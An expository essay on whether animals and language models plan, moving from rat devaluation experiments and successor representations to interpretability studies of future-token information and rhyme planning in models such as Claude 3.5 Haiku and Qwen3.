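This is a good answer for pigeons, though it rests on one bird's record and does not directly concern chicks. Hershberger's results offer a simpler answer for the chicks. The objection uses an average, but the five least successful chicks in the hardest condition reached the cup on only about 9% of trials and still chased it as persistently as any of the others.

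Allen and Bekoff also complained that tests of this kind ignore the animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson answered that natural surroundings are the wrong place to look, because evolution has fitted animals to them, so even behaviour that involves no beliefs will look rational there. They noted that the way sunflowers turn to the light can also seem purposeful. To tell whether beliefs are involved, an experimenter has to put the animal in a situation where its usual response no longer works. Heyes and Dickinson conceded, though, that a failed test is ambiguous, since the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Dickinson and Dawson found that rats trained to work for sugar solution when hungry work differently for it when thirsty, but only if they have previously had the chance to consume the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without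 that experience, their unchanged behaviour would wrongly suggest that they had no desire for the outcome. So the second criterion concerns the value a rat has learned to place on the outcome, which can lag behind its needs.

### Rats and the pellets that made them ill

Adams and Dickinson applied the second test to rats in 1981, and the rats passed. Each step of the experiment rules out a way of passing without the right kind of knowledge.

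In one experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever that delivered one kind of food pellet. They also received a second kind whether or not they pressed, so they had worked for only one of the two foods.

The experimenters then let the rats eat one of the foods and injected them with a drug that made them ill, so the rats learned to reject that food. For some rats this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for others it was the free food. Any general effect of the illness, such as being less lively or more wary of the chamber, should have been the same in both groups. The lever played no part in this stage, so no rat ever pressed it and got a pellet it had learned to dislike.

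Finally, the rats had the lever again, but pressing it produced no pellets. They therefore couldn't learn to stop pressing by tasting pellets they now disliked, and could only use what they already knew. The rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food.

To behave in this way, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing leads to this pellet and that this pellet is now bad. If it had learned only to press at the sight of a lever, because pressing had been rewarded, it would have pressed as before despite the illness. Psychologists call behaviour of that kind a *habit*.

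### Does practice turn actions into habits?

In 1982 Adams reported that the amount of training matters. Some of his rats made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500 before he taught some rats in each group to associate the pellets with illness. In a later test without pellets, the rats with 100 presses pressed less if the pellets had been linked with illness, as in the earlier experiment. The rats with 500 presses pressed just as much either way. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported a similar effect of overtraining in adult humans.

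Many textbooks adopted the idea that an act starts out directed at a goal and becomes a habit with repetition. In *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits*, Thrailkill and Bouton (2014) cautiously write that behaviour is thought to be controlled by the value of its goal after a little training, and can become insensitive to that value after more. Their caution is justified, because Colwill and Rescorla reported in 1985 and 1988 that their rats remained sensitive to a loss of value after extensive training. In 2018 de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce inflexible habits in people by overtraining them on variants of other researchers' published tasks.

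Dickinson proposed in 1985 that the results differ because the schedule of rewards matters more than the number of presses. If each press has a fixed chance of producing food, a rat that presses faster gets more, and it keeps noticing that pressing brings food. If a press produces food only after an unpredictable interval has passed, pressing faster gains almost nothing, so the rat loses track of the connection and pressing becomes a habit. But this doesn't fit all the results either. Corbit, Chieng and Balleine reported in 2014 that rats' pressing was still goal-directed after 16 sessions on an interval schedule. In experiments in 2018 where a 30-second tone signaled when pressing could bring food, Thrailkill and colleagues also found habits difficult to produce, even though they used a schedule that researchers commonly use to produce them.

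Habits are hard to identify partly because researchers infer them from the absence of an effect. If two groups of rats press equally often, the rats may be ignoring the value of the pellets, but the illness may also have been too mild, or the groups too small to reveal a difference. Omission schedules don't provide a clean second test, because a rat that has learned from long experience that pressing brings food may need many trials to learn that pressing now prevents it. The evidence supports the claim that animals and people sometimes act out of habit, but it doesn't support a rule about how much practice that takes, so one can't infer from long practice alone that an act is no longer directed at a goal.

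### Storing predictions of where one will end up

A system can pass the devaluation test without working out the consequences of its actions when it chooses. One example comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from rewards which actions to take.

Researchers usually distinguish two methods of choosing actions. A *model-free* system stores one number for each action, an estimate of the total reward that tends to follow it. Choosing is quick because the system only has to compare these numbers, but they don't include what the reward was or where it came from. A *model-based* system stores which state each action leads to and what reward each state brings. To choose, it follows these links one by one, which is slower but takes new information into account. The rats with 500 rewarded presses behaved like model-free systems, and the rats with 100 behaved like model-based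 ones.

Peter Dayan described an intermediate method in 1993. The system stores a table of predictions, the *successor representation*, in which each entry M(s,s′) gives the expected number of future visits to state s′ for a system that is now in state s. It counts later visits for less. A visit one step ahead counts as γ, a visit two steps ahead as γ², and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. In symbols, as in *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*,

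M(s,s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ],

where the sum runs over steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the system is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The system stores the rewards in a separate list, in which R(s′) is the reward it expects in state s′. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′),

with the sum running over all states s′. The system multiplies the number of times it expects to be in each place by what it expects to find there, and adds up the results.

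This separation makes the method useful because, if a reward changes, the system can update every value by changing one entry in R. *Reward Bases* writes the table as M = I + γT + γ²T² + ..., where I stands for being in the present state and T is the matrix of probabilities of going from one state to the next in one step. The method's weakness is that M already adds together the single steps in T, so if one of them changes, every entry in M that relied on it is out of date.

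### Two levers

Suppose a system can press a left or a right lever. The left lever opens a door to a green corridor, which leads to the north box. The right lever opens a door to a blue corridor, which leads to the south box. The north box contains 1 pellet, the south box contains 4, and the corridors are empty. Let γ be 0.9.

From the left lever, the north box is two steps ahead, so M(left, north) = 0.9² = 0.81 and M(left, south) = 0. From the right lever, M(right, south) = 0.81 and M(right, north) = 0. The values are V(left) = 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 and V(right) = 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, so the system presses the right lever.

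Now the experimenter swaps the pellets and puts the system straight into each box, without letting it press a lever. The system finds 4 pellets in the north box and 1 in the south, so it changes two entries in R and calculates V(left) = 3.24 and V(right) = 0.81. At its first opportunity, it presses the left lever. A model-free system would still have its old values for the levers and would press the right one.

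Suppose instead that the pellets stay where they were, but the experimenter rebuilds the corridors so that the green one leads to the south box and the blue one to the north box. He puts the system in each corridor repeatedly until it has learned where each one now leads. It still knows that the left lever opens the green corridor. That is enough information to work out that the left lever now leads to 4 pellets. But the lever entries in its table change only when it presses the levers, so it still has M(right, south) = 0.81 and presses the right lever.

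| Situation | Stored V(left) | Stored V(right) | Lever it presses | Better lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.81 | 3.24 | right | right |
| Pellets swapped | 3.24 | 0.81 | left | left |
| Corridors swapped instead | 0.81 | 3.24 | right | left |

The system may not even learn from its mistake. Suppose each press moves the lever's entries a tenth of the way toward what the corridor's entries now imply. After n presses of the right lever, V(right) = 0.81 + 2.43 × 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 0.81 but never falls below it. The left lever's stored value is exactly 0.81, so if the system always presses the lever with the higher value, it will never try the left one again. If it sometimes tries both, the left lever overtakes the right after seven presses of each.

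A similar account could explain the behavior of Adams and Dickinson's rats. A rat with only M and R would have a high entry in M for finding a pellet after a press. After the pellets made it ill, R(pellet) would fall, and so would the value of pressing. The rat would then press less in the test without pellets, as the real rats did. So the test shows that the rats represented the outcome and its value, but it doesn't show that they thought through what would happen if they pressed.

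### How people did

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, gave people a version of the lever problem. In the first experiment, 58 participants each played twenty games. In each game, they learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and said which of the two starting pictures they preferred. Then they saw the sequences again from the second picture onward. In some games the rewards had swapped places. In others, the second picture in each sequence now led to the final picture of the other sequence. In control games nothing changed. Finally, they said again which starting picture they preferred. They hadn't seen the starting pictures since the change, so they had to combine the old first step with the new later ones.

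Both changes reversed which starting picture was better. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have traditionally taken adapting to either change as a sign of model-based learning. A purely model-based learner should adapt equally well to both, a model-free learner should adapt to neither, and a learner with only a successor representation should adapt to the swapped rewards but not to the swapped pictures.

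The participants adapted to both changes, but more to the swapped rewards (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). The difference was modest, about 0.38 standard deviations (the t-value divided by the square root of the number of participants). By the same calculation, swapping the pictures had an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations compared with the control games (t(57) = 9.05). People also answered more slowly after the pictures had swapped than after the rewards had. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored predictions with step-by-step calculation, and that the slower answers may reflect the extra calculation.

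Participants learned the changed sequence as quickly as the changed reward, which counts against the idea that the sequence was just harder to learn. The second experiment addressed this more directly. Participants moved through a castle with three stages of rooms, choosing at the first stage and again at the second. In one condition, only the amounts of reward changed, but in a way that would make a person want to choose differently in a second-stage room. A successor representation has trouble with this too, because its predictions from the first room assume that the person will keep choosing as before. People's experiences in this condition closely matched those with the swapped rewards, and Momennejad and colleagues again found the difference that a stored table predicts. Their data fit a mixture and are hard to explain by either of the two standard methods, but we can't tell from them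 how large a part the stored predictions play outside such games.

The entries in M therefore depend on behaviour as well as on the layout of the world, because they predict where the system will go if it keeps acting as it has. Rats that have explored a maze without food learn the way to food faster when it appears later, but how much faster depends on how they explored. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, used M's dependence on behaviour to explain this. In an experiment by Karn and Munn, rats whose visits ended when they reached the future food location learned faster than rats that wandered for the same time and left from anywhere.

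Menezes and colleagues simulated learners with a neural-network version of the successor representation. They gave the learners 50 trials without reward, then 50 with a reward at the goal. Those whose exploration had ended at the future goal learned fastest, as the rats did. The simulations show that a stored table could produce the rats' behaviour, but not that rats have one.

### Whether such a system plans

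A system with a successor representation clearly has future encoding, since M is a table of expected future states. Whether it has a goal representation is less obvious, because R only lists what each state is worth. But the system acts to reach the states that R marks as good and changes course when R changes, so it seems too strict to say it has no goal.

The dispute is over whether the system selects means to an end. The case that it does is that it presses the left lever because, according to M, the left lever leads to the north box and, according to R, the north box is good. People often choose in the same way. Someone who takes the 8:15 train because it gets her to Leeds by ten doesn't need to think about the stations in between, and we would still say she chose the train as a means of getting there.

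The third row of the table is the evidence against it. The system had learned where the corridors went but still chose the wrong lever, even though it only had to combine two things it had learned. Suppose the walker with the umbrella had stored only where his usual habits take him. He would leave the umbrella at home when he went to the swimming pool, because the value of being dry had changed. But if he noticed a hole in it at home on Sunday, he would still take it to work in Monday's rain. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* calls behaviour based on this representation "not fully goal-directed" for this reason, and Momennejad and colleagues describe it as a subtler and more cognitive kind of habit.

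The system changes its step as soon as the goal changes, but when the link between step and goal changes, it has to experience the step again before it adjusts. It selects among means it already knows, but doesn't discover that a familiar action now leads to something else. This is less than planning in Szpunar and colleagues' sense of identifying and organising steps toward a goal. But it is clearly more than the pigeons did, since they kept pecking even when they lost the food that the pecking was supposedly for.

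The boundary moves if the system can replay remembered steps. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, describe ways to build model-based computation on the simple learning that a successor representation uses. One way is to replay remembered steps while the system is idle and update M from them. After learning about the corridors, the system could replay its old presses of the two levers, look up where the corridors lead now, and correct the entries. In the example, seven replays of each lever would be enough for it to press the left one at the next opportunity, without calculating anything when it chose. I don't think calculating in advance should stop this from counting as planning, because a traveller who works out her connections the night before has planned the journey even if in the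 morning she only remembers which train to take.

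## Future words read out of a language model's activations

Unlike a system with a successor representation, a language model has no built-in table of expected future states, and its training scores it only on predicting the next token. Researchers have nevertheless found information about later words in the activations of many models. They disagree about whether this is evidence that a model plans or only that it encodes information about the future.

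### Several words from one position

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much information the activations at a single token contain about the tokens after the next one. They used GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers and about six billion parameters. Given the text "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The activations at "in" must contain information about "New", since the model is about to output it. The question is whether they also contain information about "York" and "City".

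The researchers tried two probes and two kinds of transplant, a form of activation patching. In each transplant, they put the activations for "in" at one layer into a second run on an unrelated prompt, such as a request to be told about something, and checked whether that run also went on to "New York City". They wrote the prompts by hand for one kind of transplant, and for the other they optimised a prompt of ten artificial tokens to draw out the later words.

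The optimised prompt worked best, recovering the token after next more than 48% of the time at the middle layers. A table of which token usually follows which, compiled from 900,000 documents, was right 20.1% of the time. The comparison with the table is necessary because Pal and colleagues gave the second run the tokens that the original run had produced in between, so it already had "New" when it had to produce "York". The method was 26% accurate when the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% accurate when that probability was above 90%.

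These figures cover only places where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, so they probably overstate what one would find in running text. The transplant shows that the activations at "in" are enough to help produce "York" in a different run, but not that the original run uses them that way. In the original run, the network can still attend to "Madison Square Garden" at "New", and may compute "York" again from that phrase. Pal and colleagues did not claim to have found planning.

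### Preparing for later words, or leaving breadcrumbs

To predict "New", the network probably has to identify the place as New York, which also gives it "York". Its activations can therefore contain information about a later word even if it computed nothing specifically for that word. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this the *breadcrumbs* explanation, in which the features most useful for the present word happen to be useful later too. The alternative is *pre-caching*, in which the network computes something at the present word because it will help with later ones, even if it doesn't help now. A probe could predict the later word from the activations in either case.

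Wu and colleagues separated the two by changing how the network learns. Suppose that a model in training gives too little probability to "City". Ordinary training adjusts the computation at "York", which produced the bad prediction. It also adjusts the computations at "in" and "Garden", so that the activations there will be more useful to later tokens. Only this second adjustment rewards pre-caching. Write θᵢ for the network's weights as it uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for its error at position j. Ordinary training follows the sum

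Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all j ≥ i,

and what Wu and colleagues call *myopic* training keeps only the terms where j = i. A myopic network can still read the activations at earlier tokens, but training never adjusts those activations to make them more useful to it. The difference in error between a myopic network and an ordinary one, the *myopia gap*, therefore measures how much pre-caching is worth.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching should help a great deal. At each position, the network receives a random number x and the result of a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the network has to output x. If the coin lands heads, which happens with probability p, the network has to add up sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers. The easy way to do this is to compute and store sin(10x) as each number arrives, even though it is useless at that position. A network that waits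 has to compute ten sines at once, which is hard for the tiny two-layer networks in this experiment.

| Probability p of heads | Chance that a stored sine is never needed | Error, ordinary training | Error, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The second column is (1 − p)¹⁰. Wu and colleagues divided the errors by p to make the rows comparable. When p was 1, the myopic network did no better than one that always outputs zero. The ordinary networks solved the task, and probes found sin(10x) in their activations at the position where x arrived. The probes could not have computed the sine themselves, because they were linear and x has almost no linear correlation with sin(10x).

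On real text, the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. They measured error by cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token more probability. The ordinary model scored 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a model that could not read earlier tokens 5.33. Reading earlier tokens therefore lowered the ordinary model's error by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%. The remaining 0.12 means that the myopic model gave the right token about 11% less probability than the ordinary one, on a geometric average.

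Wu and colleagues also tested how much preparing for later words reduces the ordinary model's accuracy on the next one. They trained another network only to predict the next token, and it read its past activations from the finished ordinary model. It scored 3.26, an improvement of just 0.02, so the reduction is very small. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do.

They then tested models from the Pythia family, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the myopia gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. This is good evidence that the gap grows, but only a rough guide to how much. They did not have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from copies that had already had ordinary training. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, and a model gains little from preparing far ahead in a passage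 that short.

Even where the network clearly pre-caches, it does so whether or not the stored value will be needed. With p at 0.01, it computes and stores a sine at every position, though nine times in ten nothing will ever use it. The stored sine also carries little information about any later answer, which depends on coins the network has not yet seen. The network stores the sine because doing so helped on average during training. To show means-selection, it would have to store the sine when it was going to be needed and omit it otherwise.

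### How far ahead the information reaches

Pal and colleagues looked only a few tokens ahead. Ma and Rui, whose main experiments concern rhyme, looked further ahead to check their method. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, always choosing the most likely token. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the passages to predict the token that the model would write at various distances ahead, and tested the probes on the other 200. They counted a probe as correct if the token was among its top five predictions.

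Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that uses only token frequency. With about 21,000 test tokens per measurement, the probes are unlikely to have missed a large effect by chance. But a thousand passages is little training data for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, and a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find. The control does show that being able to read off a word eight tokens ahead isn't a general property of language models, so if the same probes succeed at that distance on some special kind of text, that success needs an explanation.

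How far the information reaches also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes, on the ground that a probe's score mixes what the activations contain with what the probe itself can learn. They trained helper networks to compress large blocks of activations into a single code from a fixed list, then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. From the counts they calculated *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

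I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

The fraction is the ratio that equaled 1.55 for "starving" and "rabbit" in the couplet example, and mutual information is the average of that ratio's logarithm. With base-2 logarithms, the middle word and the ending in that example share about 0.51 bits, roughly half of the 0.97 bits needed to identify the ending.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to continue sentences of an invented language with strict grammatical rules. They measured the mutual information between a code for everything the network had computed before it began to write and a code for its state at each later token. By the tenth token, it had dropped to about a fifth of its initial value.

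In the other task, the prompt listed the connections in a network of numbered points in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Here the information did not fade in the same way. On paths with four points between the start and the goal, it stayed comparatively high throughout. On paths with two, the activations before the model began writing carried more information about the second point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works back from the goal. That would be a sensible strategy, but their measure only shows that two sets of activations depend on each other and can't show the order in which the network found the points.

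Each path problem also had two correct paths and a decoy, with no points in common. When the model wrote one correct path, the researchers could measure whether its earlier activations also carried information about the other.

| Training | Paths | Information about the unused correct path, relative to the decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | Short | 7.60 | 92% |
| Several tokens ahead | Short | 6.29 | 88% |
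| Next token only | Long | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens ahead | Long | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the networks carried more information about the path they did not take than about a wrong one. This resembles the couplet writer weighing "rabbit" against "habit" without committing to either. Training a network to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference. But the figures are averages over many problems, so they can't show that a network represented both paths on any particular problem, or that it compared them before choosing. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues write that they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

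### Reading off a whole answer before it begins

A model's activations may contain information about its whole answer, such as how long it will be, even if they don't encode which word the model will write eight places later. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in the activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything.

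The researchers tried to predict six attributes of a model's answer. Two concern its form, namely its length in tokens and the number of reasoning steps in a maths solution. Two concern its content, namely which animal appears in a story and which multiple-choice option the model picks after explaining its reasoning. The last two are whether the answer will be correct and whether the model will correctly agree or disagree with a factual claim. For each attribute, the researchers had models of seven or eight billion parameters answer many prompts, then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the attribute from the activations. They kept the probe size and layer that worked best and tested the probe on prompts it had not seen.

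For one chat model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual answer length was 0.85, where 1 would mean the probe had ordered the answers perfectly by length. For the number of reasoning steps, it was 0.82. When Dong and colleagues trained the probes on one collection of prompts and tested them on another, the correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.66. On the other four attributes, the probes beat random guessing. Within each family of models, the probes did better on larger models. Dong and colleagues had decided in advance that a model exhibits "response planning" if a probe makes better than trivial predictions, so they concluded that the models plan at least part of their answers as soon as they have read the prompt.

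The prompt offers a simpler explanation for much of this. A request for an essay gets a longer answer than a request for a date, and a six-step maths problem tends to get a six-step solution. Someone who had never seen the model could make fair predictions from the question alone. The probe may be detecting how hard or open the question is, and that signal would also carry over from one set of prompts to another. Beating random guessing doesn't rule this out, so a better baseline for testing whether the model plans would be a predictor that uses only the text of the prompt.

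Another difficulty is that the models always output the most likely token, so the prompt fixed the whole answer and all its attributes. Some function from prompt to attribute therefore had to exist, and the experiment shows that a small probe can approximate it from the activations. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet extended the method to models that generate text with some randomness.

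Two of their other findings can be interpreted in more than one way. The probes' accuracy was high at the start of the model's answer, dropped in the middle and recovered toward the end. Dong and colleagues think the model outlines its answer, then writes word by word, then returns to the plan. But they trained these probes at the end of the prompt, and the probes may fail mid-answer simply because the network stores the same information differently there. They also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers or to name the animal in advance. The models did much worse than the probes, and the ones without chat training were at or below chance. The models may have plans they can't report, or they may never use the information in their activations.

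### A predictable future without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding an attribute of a future word from a model's activations doesn't show that the model has a plan. They give the example of a model that counts in twos, and mention another that always outputs the same word, which has an even more predictable future and just as little to plan. They also object that the model may not use the decoded information.

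Dong and colleagues anticipated part of this. In their example, a model answers yes or no in either French or English, and a probe could seem to predict *oui* rather than *yes* when it had only detected the language of the first token. To exclude such shortcuts, they define planning as encoding an attribute that one can't infer directly from the next token, which is why they had their models give an explanation before choosing an option. Under this definition, a model that counts in twos isn't planning, because one can infer 6 from 4, and neither is the model that always outputs one word.

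A small change to the example shows that a model could meet Dong and colleagues' definition without planning. Suppose that a model has memorised a hundred poems, many of which begin with "The", and that it recites whichever one the prompt names. The next token isn't enough to predict the tenth word, but the title is, so a probe could learn to predict the tenth word from the activations at the end of the prompt. By the definition, the model has planned that word. Yet it may simply be producing each word from the title and the words before it, as people do with a poem they know by heart. The definition excludes cases where the next token is enough to predict the later word, but not cases where the prompt is.

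Hanna and Ameisen ran an experiment on the animal stories to test the complaint about unused information. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals, usually more than 600, and trained the same kind of probe on the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, they got similar results. The probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first, where 1 is perfect and guessing among the four animals would score about 0.25. Among the Qwen3 models, the 8B and 32B versions came close to 0.6 and the rest stayed below 0.5.

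They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal and, at every layer, replaced the activations at the first prompt's last token with those from the second. If the model had already chosen its animal by that token and was using that choice to write the story, the second prompt's animal should have appeared in the first prompt's story. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested. In most cases the animal did not change, although the replacement guaranteed that the story would begin with the second prompt's next token.

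This is strong evidence that the decodable animal at the last token mostly did not determine the animal in the story, but weaker evidence that nothing in the network had determined it in advance. The patch left the rest of the prompt untouched, so the network could still use information from those earlier tokens. Hanna and Ameisen note that if several features determine the animal, one would have to change all of them. They also report that the patch worked better on Llama-3 8B, the only one of Dong and colleagues' models they tested, than on the Qwen3 models. Dong and colleagues did no such interventions, but list them as future work and say that one has to establish causation before relying on these representations.

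The models' sentences give Hanna and Ameisen another reason to doubt that the models planned which animals to mention. In one, a family is polishing a car when "a small, curious fox" darts into the garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written those words before anything in it specified a fox.

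## Rhyme words represented before the line is written

Rhyming couplets are a good place to look for a goal that a language model represents in advance. The last word of a couplet has to rhyme with the line above and make sense in its own line, and a writer who doesn't think about it until she reaches it may find that no word does both. A storyteller, by contrast, can bring in a fox at almost any point without preparing for it. Couplets also give researchers a rough idea of what to look for, because the first line determines the rhyme sound.

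### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Taking the most likely token at each step, Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected it to improvise, with features for the right sound and meaning together favouring "rabbit" at the last moment.

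To find out, they trained a helper network whose 30 million features approximately reproduce Haiku's computations, and traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit". The resulting map shows influences inside the helper network and can only suggest how Haiku itself works, so they checked it by changing the same features in Haiku.

The map showed that features for words that rhyme with "it" were active at "it", the last token of the first line. These fed features at the next token, the line break, for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The word features fed others that were active just before the end of the second line and made Haiku write "rabbit". So Haiku's activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible last words before it had written any of the second line, which does not look like improvisation.

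Lindsey and colleagues then looked for the planning site, the token at which a change would redirect the last word. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and boosted a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at one token at a time. The intervention affected the last word only at the line break. If Haiku had worked out the ending anew at each token, a change at the line break would no longer have had an effect by the last word.

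That is evidence of forward planning. Means-selection also requires the words before the ending to depend on it, and Lindsey and colleagues traced one such word, "like". The "rabbit" features at the line break fed a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. "Like" has no special connection with rabbits, so its appearance is hard to explain by word association. It appears because the line reaches "rabbit" through a comparison.

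They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. (Since 70% of 25 is not a whole number, they presumably tried both words in every poem and succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts.) After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which differs from the first word onward. With "rabbit", it kept "Illuminating the" and wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Some results are less graceful, such as the line "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude. One line in the list of successes ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

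The 70% figure describes what Haiku does with a plan inserted by someone else. The evidence is weaker on how often Haiku makes its own plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, either their helper network had no feature for the planned word or Haiku didn't plan, and they could not tell which. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are a biased sample of successes. The couplet is good evidence that Haiku can write toward a word it has represented in advance, but not of how often it writes verse that way.

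A second couplet, from a newer Claude model, adds a little. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, uses a different tool, which assigns every word in the vocabulary its own direction in the activations. The tool starts from the average effect of a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ and token t on the final layer, at the same token or any later one:

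J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], for t′ ≥ t.

The average covers a thousand ordinary texts. Combining J with the matrix that turns final-layer activations into word scores gives each word a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later.

Given "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The tool already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped the "fight" direction for the "light" direction, "coming" changed to "morning" and the couplet ended in "morning light". The tool is built to produce the change in the last word. The change from "coming" to "morning" is more interesting, though association might explain it, since "morning" goes so naturally with "light". The researchers made this kind of swap at every token, not only at the line break, so the result can't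 show where the plan was. It is also a single couplet, with no success rate. It confirms that the Haiku result was not peculiar to one tool or one model. It is most useful because "fight" and "light" both rhyme with "night", which matters for an objection discussed below.

### Twenty-three open models, and five more closely

Haiku's weights are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it. Several have run versions on models that anyone can download and have reached different conclusions.

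Maar and colleagues tested 23 such models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten rhyme families (sets of words that rhyme) and had a Claude model write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these lines to compute the steering vectors that shift a line from one family to another, and tested the vectors on the remaining 20, sampling 50 second lines for each. When they steered at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the right one without steering. The exceptions were among the models that rhymed worst without steering. These figures are close to best-case because they used the layer and position where steering worked best for each model and each pair of families.

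Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by checking whether the model would still produce the rhyme word without the first line. Gemma2 9B, for instance, followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers would then delete both the first line and the word "light", and ask the model to complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden". Without the first line, the model has no rhyme to match and can only use the remaining words, so if it still produces "light", those words were leading up to it.

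In all 23 models, the regenerated word belonged to the intended family more often than chance, measured as the average rate at which words from the other families appeared. The steered lines did about as well as the unsteered ones. Maar and colleagues concluded that implicit planning is universal and begins at one billion parameters. The steering vectors may carry more than sound, since a vector averaged over lines ending in words like "pain" and "rain" could also encode sadness or weather, which would change the middle of a line too. But this can't explain the result for the unsteered lines, where no vector was added.

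Hanna and Ameisen reached a different conclusion about five Qwen3 models, a family that Maar and colleagues had also tested. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and found that the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, rhymed about 60% of the time. They traced the features behind the successful rhymes. A typical couplet was "Fury burns where calm once stayed / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of planning in the first half of the second line. Then features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. These caused the model to retrieve features for the sound "-ayed" from the end of the first line, and the sound features stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

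At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original sound features by −3 and those of another rhyme by 7. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these models plan forward. The words in the middle of the line also changed, but Hanna and Ameisen recognized that this doesn't establish backward planning, because words can change without becoming better suited to the new ending.

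They therefore took the old second line and the steered second line, removed the last word from each, and had the model finish both while steering it toward the new rhyme. If the steered line had been written to lead up to the new rhyme, the model should have found the rhyme more easily when finishing that line, but it did equally well with both. They concluded that Qwen3 models do little backward planning in couplets, even though the largest can choose "an" to match an upcoming "accountant".

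The two tests differ in the text the model is given. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the rhyme could come only from the middle words, and even a slight tendency in those words would show up. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model toward the new sound. A model that looks up the sound just before it needs it will find a rhyme even if the middle words haven't prepared for one, so a little preparation would make no visible difference. The thresholds also differ, and it is easier to beat chance than to beat the line the model would have written anyway.

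Both results can be true of the same Qwen3 model. The middle words of its lines hint at the rhyme enough that a reader who hasn't seen the first line can guess the rhyme word better than chance, but not enough to help a writer who already knows it. Whether this counts as backward planning depends on how much the earlier words must contribute. Hanna and Ameisen's test is better for means-selection, because a means should make the end easier to reach.

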